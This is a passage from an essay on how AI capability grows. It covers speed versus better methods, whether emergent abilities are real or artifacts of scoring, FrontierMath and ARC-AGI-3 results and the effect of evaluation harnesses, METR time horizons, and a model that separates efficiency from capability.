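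Human review became a bottleneck, as Pinker's idea would predict, but the company got around it by having machines do much of the reviewing. The share of changes that programmers later had to undo did not rise. This is mildly reassuring, but the measure would miss faults that nobody has noticed yet, and He and colleagues treat it only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

Other organisations have also been reviewing code less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 code collections from 224 organisations. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36 percent as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024 on changes with traces of AI use, and 46 percent as many on other changes. Since comments fell on both, the visible use of AI can't be the whole explanation. Reviewers with too much to read may be skimming everything,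 or some of the other changes may come from AI that left no trace.

These studies are good evidence that speeding up one step of a job strains the next. The study by He and colleagues did not measure how much the extra code accomplished, so the company's useful output may have grown by less than its count of pull requests. Both studies are much weaker evidence about minds that are faster at everything. A programmer who thought a thousand times as fast could also review, test and plan a thousand times as fast, so less of the work would still go at its old pace. An AI tool also differs from a faster programmer, because people understand code they have written by hand but may have to work out what a tool's code does after receiving it.

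The measured gains are also small and recent, so extrapolating from a doubling to a thousandfold speed-up would be rash. He and colleagues recall that the computers bought by companies between the 1970s and the 1990s raised productivity only when the companies also reorganised their work. The same may happen with AI, but reorganising an office can't remove a step that depends on chemistry or on customers deciding what they want.

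### More computing, more copies or better methods

If speed alone is not enough, AI systems may need better methods to go far beyond us. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, ask whether more computing power could turn a human-level AI into a superintelligent one. They count an AI as superintelligent only if, on virtually any task, it would outperform tens of thousands of well-organised experts who had ten years to work on it.

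In theory, more computing is enough, because some brute-force methods get ever closer to the ideal agent AIXI as their resources grow, but in practice they run out of resources almost immediately. Successful programs rely on assumptions about where good answers are likely to be. A chess engine, for example, examines only a small part of the possible games. But an assumption that makes a search manageable may also exclude the best answer, and then no amount of extra computing will find it. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect a single system to need new methods as well as more computing to keep improving.

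Current models reportedly do better when they can compute for longer before answering, but the gains level off fairly quickly. This is about as close as anyone has come to running Vinge's experiment on a real system. It suggests that running one of today's models faster would not make it superintelligent, although a newer model's gains may level off at a much higher point.

The answer could be different for a large group. If companies could run millions or billions of human-level systems, each far faster than a person, Genewein and colleagues think it would be hard to deny that the group was superintelligent, even if none of the systems was a genius. But they leave open whether near-identical copies could work together as well as people with different skills do. The Einstein example raises the same problem, since a thousand copies of him might all have spent their later years on the same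 unified theory.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks adding more minds is a poor substitute for having one that can do more steps in sequence. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he cites a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat "the World", a team of some 50,000 people who voted on each move. The team played far better than its average member could have, but voters could share only a little of what each of them had worked out. A single member who thought 50,000 times as fast would have had 137 years' worth of thinking for each day of the game. That might be long enough to become a very strong player, though perhaps not one as strong as Kasparov.

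Yudkowsky also uses speed to question forecasts about technology. At a million times normal speed, a community of minds would go through as many years of thinking as separate the birth of Socrates from the death of Turing in about 21 hours. He finds it hard to believe that such minds would still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of computer chips. They surely would not need that long to design the chips, but manufacturing takes around three months, which they would experience as 250,000 years. They might invent a quicker process, but they would have to build and test it at the speed of ordinary machinery.

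### Which minds speed would transform

The most likely candidate for a superior kind of mind is a sped-up, varied community of human-level minds working on mathematics, software or theory. Its members could check one another's work, train newcomers and replace methods that had stopped producing results. They could finish a century's work in five weeks, before anyone thinking at ordinary speed had time to respond. In Adler's terms, that would be at least a superficial difference in kind, because the group could finish work in time when we couldn't, and its speed would explain why. Speeding up a community of cancer researchers would make less difference, because they would still have to spend much of their time waiting for patients and cells.

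The effect of speeding up a single mind depends on the mind and the problem. Speed would have made Einstein astonishing for a few days, and perhaps for much longer if he had changed his interests. Davis's mediocre scientist would mostly have written more papers. Vinge's dog would get better at things dogs already do, such as catching a ball, but would gain almost nothing else.

A thought experiment by Genewein and colleagues could distinguish AIs that more speed would transform from those it wouldn't. They imagine training a language model only on what people knew before Newton, and think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity. Humans got there from Newton's *Principia* in 228 years, by observing the world and inventing concepts such as the electromagnetic field. At a thousand times the speed, this would take 83 days plus however long the observations take,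 but a model that can't form new concepts would not get there at either speed.

As with the chess program, extra time has the same effect as extra speed when there is no deadline, so one can find out which sort of mind a system has without building a faster machine. One can give the system a problem it has failed to solve and let it work ten times as long, and then ten times as long again. If it keeps getting further, more speed would help. If it stops making progress after the first hour, a faster computer would only bring it to the same point sooner.

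## Judging jumps in AI capability

A capability jump is a large change, on some measure, in what successive AI systems can do. Whether a jump appears depends partly on how people score the systems. If they give marks only for a complete solution to a hard problem, a system that improves steadily may score nothing for a long time and then almost full marks. Anyone who claims that a jump has happened is therefore making a claim about the measure as well as the systems.

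### One improvement on four scales

Suppose an AI system has to do a 100-step calculation in which any mistake spoils the answer. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, it gets the whole calculation right with probability *p*¹⁰⁰. Engineers then release three more versions, each making a tenth as many mistakes as the one before.

| Version | Steps right | 100-step tasks right | Task length with an even chance of success | Average steps per mistake |
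|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.003% | about 7 steps | 10 |
| 2 | 99% | 37% | about 69 steps | 100 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 90% | about 693 steps | 1,000 |
| 4 | 99.99% | 99% | about 6,931 steps | 10,000 |

If we count correct steps, progress is slowing down, because the gains shrink from 9 percentage points to 0.9 and then 0.09. If we count complete tasks, version 1 is useless, version 3 usually works, and version 4 is only a little better. In the last two columns, each version is about ten times as good as the one before, so there is no jump.

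The task lengths come from solving *p*ᴴ = *s* for *H*, which gives *H* = ln *s*/ln *p*. Here *p* is the chance of getting each step right, *H* is the number of steps, and *s* is the desired success rate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress seem to slow while the length of task a system can finish is growing fast.

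All the columns are accurate, but which one is most useful depends on the task. Someone who copies 100 addresses onto envelopes misdirects one envelope per mistake, so the share of correct steps is the useful figure. Someone who types a 100-digit key has to get every digit right, so the useful figure is the chance of finishing without a mistake. When the jump comes also depends on the length of the task. On a task of 10,000 steps, version 3 succeeds about once in 22,000 attempts, and version 4 succeeds 37 percent of the time.

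Real systems do not follow the formula exactly. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. At every turn they named a word and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first total right, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of the tasks. One reason was that models made more mistakes when the conversation already contained their earlier ones. The researchers confirmed this by inserting wrong totals themselves.

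Models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, and Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best, could carry out 432. If each model had an even chance of completing a run of that length, and the formula holds, GPT-5 got about 99.97 percent of its steps right and Claude 4 Sonnet about 99.84 percent. A test of a few hundred separate steps would probably not have shown the difference between them.

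Steady progress of this sort can require enormous increases in computing. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) estimates that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much computing for training, if nothing else improves. At that rate, each new version in the table would need about three million times as much as the last.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

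In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) described what looked like many jumps of this kind. They called an ability emergent if larger language models have it and smaller ones do not. They traced the idea to Anderson's "More Is Different" and defined emergence in general as when "quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior".

In one example from Wei and colleagues, language models had to add three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then did much better than chance. Google's LaMDA models improved in the same way at about 10²³ operations. Wei and colleagues said nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the results of smaller models.

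In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the suddenness came from the scoring. If a four-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right 30 percent of the time scores 0.8 percent. At 60 percent per digit it scores 13 percent, and at 90 percent it scores 66 percent. When researchers use a smoother score, such as the probability the model gives to the correct text, many of the sudden rises become gradual. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage existed only because of "the programmers' choice of metric".

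Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. They measured the smoother score on six of their tasks and found that it improved even in small models whose answers were no better than guesses. But they thought this could not fully explain the jumps, because some occurred on multiple-choice questions, which have no long answer to get partly right.

A continuous score can also rise without any gain in ability. Suppose a model gives each of a question's four options a probability of 1 percent, with the rest going to words that aren't options. A larger model gives each option 20 percent. The probability of the correct answer has risen twentyfold, but both models are only guessing. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) makes this objection, and holds that a score for multiple-choice questions should reflect whether a model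 can tell right options from wrong ones. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes the 2024 paper's conclusion that some abilities appear when a model's error at predicting its training text falls past a tipping point, and that the tipping point remains even with continuous scores.

Some of the disagreement is about what "emergent" means. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), other researchers call an ability emergent if nobody trained the model for it, whether or not it appears suddenly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears suddenly on a pass-or-fail score but gradually on a finer one. It should if somebody needs results that meet the pass mark. For example, a person who needs the correct total of an invoice can't use one with only three of its four digits right.

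### What repeated training runs showed

Both sides had mostly compared one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the model's starting values and the order of its examples. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then had to add 40-digit numbers in the test.

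At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that had learned to add longer numbers and those that hadn't. The proportion that had learned rose gradually with size. But someone who trained only one model of each size could easily see a sudden jump, because one model happened to fail and the next largest happened to succeed. Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they used a continuous score, so the scoring had not created them.

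A model could also need a minimum size to learn a task. One-layer models never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were, and the first highly successful models had three layers. Most three-layer models still failed, so the minimum was well below the size at which success became typical.

Zhao and colleagues then tested a real language model, a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion adjustable numbers. They made 80 copies, scrambled the last layer of each differently, and trained them further on news articles and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5 percent of the text, almost all 80 copies scored near zero. At 10 percent the copies split into two groups, and above 20 percent all scored at about the level of guessing or better. This is a weaker example of a new ability than the addition, because the groups differed mainly in whether a copy had learned to answer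 in the multiple-choice format.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside language models as they learned. A model's attention heads determine how much each earlier word affects the next prediction. In one task, a model saw the numbers from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8, and had to predict another 9. For most of training, it gave the right answer almost no probability. Then the probability jumped between one saved copy and the next. At the same point, some heads stopped drawing on all the earlier text about equally and began to pick out the number to copy.

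To test whether the heads were responsible, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later copy and put them into the earlier one. The earlier copy could then do most of what the later one could. The jump came at different times in different runs, and sooner on average in larger models. The models were small and the tasks very simple, but the experiment shows that a sudden gain on a test can come from an equally sudden change in how a model works.

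Both sides' original claims need qualifying. Some of the jumps reported in 2022 were probably effects of scoring, but a single model can also acquire an ability abruptly, and that change remains abrupt under better scoring. There may be no particular model size at which the ability appears, though. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

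### A steady index and two sudden benchmarks

The same contrast appears in the results of the most advanced AI systems. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into its Capabilities Index, which has lately risen by about 14 to 16 points a year. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's set of extremely hard mathematics problems, have risen much less evenly. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5 percent in July 2025 and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 percent 14 months later. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, the best score rose from 0.5 percent to 62.7 percent in less than six months of 2026.

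An index can rise steadily while individual tests leap. If twelve tests each went from 0 to 100 percent in a different month of the year, their average would rise by about 8 points every month. Epoch's index is more elaborate than an average. Fogelson and colleagues describe the method, which assumes that each test has a difficulty *d* and that a model with capability *c* gets a score of roughly

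1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*c* − *d*)</sup>)

where *a* says how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. The score follows an S-shaped curve. It barely moves while *c* is far below *d*, climbs quickly when the two are close, and levels off near 100 percent. The researchers then work backwards from many scores to find the values of *c* and *d* that fit best.

On this curve, each additional point of capability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same amount. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) So we can check whether steady progress explains the two leaps:

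| | Odds at the start | Odds at the end | Increase | Time for the odds to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 1 to 19 | 41 to 1 | about 770-fold in 14 months | about 6 weeks |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 1 to 199 | 1.7 to 1 | about 330-fold in under 6 months | about 3 weeks |

The curve makes the FrontierMath result much less dramatic, since the odds could have doubled every six weeks without progress suddenly speeding up. But it does not explain why the odds rose twice as fast on ARC-AGI-3. That test may separate models more sharply, or developers may have begun to work on this type of game once it was public. The comparison is also rough, because ARC-AGI-3 rewards systems for using few actions as well as for winning.

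The 5 percent score was on the original 50 FrontierMath Tier 4 problems, and the 97.6 percent score was on a corrected set of 43. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the corrections fixed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. If 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the early score would have been about 9 percent on the rest. The corrections can therefore explain at most a small part of the rise.

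### Two scores on the same day

On the day of its release, GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 percent with one harness (the software surrounding the model) and 99.9 percent with another. Buntz (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that a system playing the benchmark's games gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal for itself. It does this over many separate requests, and the harness controls what it can remember from one to the next.

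With the Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, the model could keep only the notes it chose to write. A person would have similar trouble solving a puzzle if their memory were wiped after every move and they had only a notepad. The Provider Adapter also preserved the model's hidden reasoning and condensed long conversations, letting it build on earlier work. The Provider Adapter produced the better result and was cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000, presumably because the model had less to work out again.

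The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none. That was 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort with the Standard harness. Many reports had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, but Sol had used the Standard harness.

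The headline overstates the case, because the model also mattered. With the Standard harness, the fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8 percent and Astra's 62.7 percent. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that preserving Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations tripled its scores, but even tripling 7.8 percent would give only about 23 percent.

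A better harness may help some models far more than that. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI systems, says that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 percent with the company's harness, compared with an official score of 30.16 percent. The company is describing its own product, so the claim needs independent confirmation. If the claim is right, an older model could already do nearly everything on the test, and its official score was low because of the Standard harness.

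Anyone comparing models should hold the harness fixed, just as the slowed Dell kept its memory and screen while only the processor changed. Someone who wants to use the system should care more about its score with the best harness they can get. Someone worried about how a model could be misused cannot rely on a low score from a poor harness.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has tried to measure progress on a single scale. It records how long skilled people take to do a range of software and research tasks, then tests which ones a model can finish. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the best models' horizon doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, or every 131 days counting only from 2023.

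The horizon is closely related to the fourth column of the table of versions. If a model makes a mistake on a small fraction *ε* of steps, it has an even chance of completing a task of about 0.69/*ε* steps, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Fogelson and colleagues use this relation to explain why horizons can grow exponentially while error rates slowly approach zero.

A scale based on how long tasks take humans has no upper limit of 100 percent, although a particular set of tasks can still run out. METR said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. A single number also leaves out several things that matter for judging a jump.

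A time horizon figure doesn't show how much it depends on the choice of tasks. On a test of shell trajectories, ENIAC would have had a time horizon of at least 20 hours in 1946, since by Weik's figures a person needed about that long to compute each one. That is longer than METR can reliably measure for any AI model. METR's tasks are much more varied, but they are mostly about software, and a model may have a very different horizon in law or plumbing.

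An even chance of success is also too low for many purposes. If a model with an eight-hour horizon were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, it would have a 99 percent chance of success only on tasks of up to seven minutes. Someone who can easily check the result may be happy with a tool that works half the time, but someone who can't check it needs to go by the seven-minute figure.

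The smooth trend also doesn't show which increases cross a practical threshold. Doubling the horizon from four hours to eight might let a model take over a whole day's job, while doubling it again to sixteen might add little for an employer whose jobs all fit into a day. Fogelson and colleagues give a similar example of two software engineers. One checks an AI tool's code every few hours and wants it to be right each time, so once the tool is nearly always right, a better one helps little. The other wants to leave the tool alone for as long as possible, and benefits from every increase in the horizon.

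These engineers would disagree about whether expensive models were pulling away from cheap ones. Fogelson and colleagues prove that on any measure with an upper limit, a model trained on a fixed budget eventually catches up with one whose budget keeps growing, as long as both keep benefiting from better chips and methods. On a measure without a limit, the gap may never close. In their example, which uses METR's trend, the gap keeps widening when measured in hours, but on four-hour tasks it widens and then closes. In chess, a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion, so a stronger program makes no difference to anyone who only wants to beat people.

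### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli proposes a clearer line between degree and kind in AI progress. He asks whether AI systems could keep speeding up AI research without more chips or human researchers. Earlier models of this process usually treated research as a single quantity, so that enough weak researchers could replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

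The paper therefore separates two kinds of progress:

- **Capability** is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all.
- **Efficiency** is how much useful work AI does, for a given amount of computing, on the tasks it can already do.

Doing the same task better counts as efficiency, just like doing it more cheaply. Only a newly automated task counts as capability.

In Tadepalli's model, neither sort of progress can replace the other. If AI can do a share *α* of the tasks and people must do the rest, research can go at most

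(1/(1 − *α*))<sup>1/(1 − *σ*)</sup>

times as fast as it would with people alone, however efficient the AI becomes. Here *σ* measures how far more work on one task can make up for less on another. If *α* is 90 percent and *σ* is zero, the limit is 10, the same as in Amdahl's law. With Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61 for *σ*, it is about 370. More capability without more efficiency fails for a different reason. The same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks, so total research can never exceed what the people and the AI could supply between them.

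Research can keep accelerating only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Tadepalli expresses each condition as a ratio that must exceed 1. The estimates are 1.07 for efficiency (range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (range 0.60 to 8.22), so both ranges extend below 1. Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49 percent of simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability that such an acceleration will happen.

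The table of versions is a good test of this line. Suppose an AI system cleans up experimental data in 100 steps, and version 3 replaces version 2. If each step counts as a task, version 2 could already do all of them and version 3 does them slightly better, so the improvement is a gain in efficiency. If the whole job counts as one task, and a system can do a task when it succeeds at least half the time, then version 2 couldn't do it and version 3 can, so the same improvement is a gain in capability.

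Deadlines also make it hard to tell a gain in efficiency from a new capability. When the time needed to compute a 24-hour weather forecast fell from 24 hours to five minutes, the machines did the same calculation faster, which is a gain in efficiency. But forecasting tomorrow's weather before tomorrow was a new task, because the machines could complete enough steps in time for the first time. In a more current example, AI tools and people each reviewed most of the code changes at the software company that He and colleagues studied, so it is hard to say whether AI had automated code review or was helping with it.

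So the line is only as definite as the list of tasks. It works well if people first write down each task, its deadline and the quality they require. Nobody has a complete list of this kind for AI research, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon, assuming that AI can do every task shorter than the horizon and none that are longer. By the paper's figures, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. But a model's horizon can double just because the model makes half as many mistakes on steps it could already do. Some of the improvement measured as capability is therefore efficiency under the definition.

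Tadepalli also acknowledges that the model does not account for skill beyond the human level. If an AI system became far better than any person at choosing which experiments to run, the model would count this as a gain in efficiency, equivalent to making ordinary choices with fewer resources. That may be reasonable for labelling data, but it is much less reasonable for the kind of insight that Aaronson and Pinker were arguing about, because a thousand ordinary ideas may be worth less than one good one.

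### Smooth measures found afterwards

Once people know what happened, they can always find a measure on which progress looks smooth, so a sceptic may say that arguments about smoothness are empty. If three systems score 1, 2 and 50, someone can invent a scale on which they score 1, 2 and 3, and can turn any other series of rising scores into a straight line in the same way. Someone can just as easily make a small improvement look like a leap from failure to success by setting a pass mark between the two scores.

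How sudden a jump seems also depends on how often people check. Engineers working on the 100-step task might have tested versions that got 95, 97 and 98 percent of the steps right. They would have seen the success rate on the whole task climb from 0.6 percent to 5 and then 13. The public saw only the releases, where the rate went from almost zero to 37 percent.

A better test is whether people can use a measure to make predictions. Wei and colleagues' smoother score failed this test because it showed that small models were improving, but not when they would start to give correct answers. The error rate in the table passes, at least while the assumptions hold. Someone who knew about versions 1 and 2 and expected another tenfold cut in mistakes could have predicted before the release that version 3 would succeed 90 percent of the time.

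A difference in kind is possible even when a smooth measure predicts the change perfectly. We can calculate how much heat a block of ice must absorb to melt, for example, but liquid water still differs in kind from ice. To judge a jump in AI capability, we need to know whether the pass mark reflects a practical requirement, like the length of runway an airliner needs, or was chosen to make a graph look impressive.

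### Knowing in advance which gains will matter

It is harder to answer the objection that nobody can say beforehand which gain in quantity will matter. Experts got this wrong in one of Wei and colleagues' examples. In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one worked example. Its developers suggested that the design might be at fault, and recommended trying one that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, a larger model with the same basic design, later did better than chance after training with about eight times as much computing.

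Prediction is easier when people can calculate the threshold from the task, as they can for playing a film or breaking a cipher. But for much of what people want from AI, such as running a company or having a good idea in physics, nobody can calculate how many operations are needed.

People can choose a threshold in advance even if they can't predict when a system will cross it. Fogelson and colleagues list dangerous abilities that may cause most of their harm once a model is good enough at them, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. A developer can run the same test for this ability on every new model, so that nobody has to decide afterward whether a change was important.

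The findings of Zhao and colleagues suggest that developers could get earlier warning of a new ability by training several models of the same size. If 5 percent of training runs at that size produce the ability, a developer who trains one model will miss it 19 times out of 20. With 20 runs, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 64 percent. This is practical only for small models, because large ones are too expensive to train repeatedly. It also works only for abilities that someone has thought to test. Similarly, the people who doubted that the world needed many computers had a reasonable list of calculations to be done, but they had not thought of using computers for films.

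### Questions for a claimed jump

When a company or a researcher claims that an AI system represents a jump, four questions help to establish what changed:

- Which task became possible?
- What threshold did the system cross, and who or what set it?
- Could cheaper or slower means already do the task?
- Did the system change, or the measure, or both?

The weather forecasts and the two benchmarks give quite different answers.

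| | Weather forecasts, 1950 to about 1952 | FrontierMath Tier 4, 2025 to 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, March to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task that became possible | Computing tomorrow's weather before it arrives | Solving nearly all of a fixed set of very hard problems by machine | Learning most of a set of unfamiliar games by machine |
| Threshold | 24 hours, set by the weather | None outside the test | The median person's number of actions, which Astra beat on 96% of levels |
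| Cheaper or slower means | Slower machines could do the same calculation, but too late | Expert mathematicians could solve such problems, given time | People could solve every game |
| What changed | The machine | The AI systems and the problem set | The AI systems, and also the harness for the score of 99.9% |

In OpenAI's announcement of Astra, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calls the model a "meaningful step change". The answers in the table partly support him. Beating a typical person at learning a new game is a threshold that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of percentage, and the software cannot explain the rise with the Standard harness. But the answer to the question about other means limits his claim, because people could solve every game on the test.

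The rise on FrontierMath is harder to interpret, because we can't infer from a score of 97.6 percent what people can now do that they couldn't do before. Solving an open problem in mathematics is better evidence. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3, had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that dates from the 1970s. If the proof is correct, the model completed a definite task that mathematicians had been attempting by slower means for about fifty years, and the result can't be an artifact of scoring.
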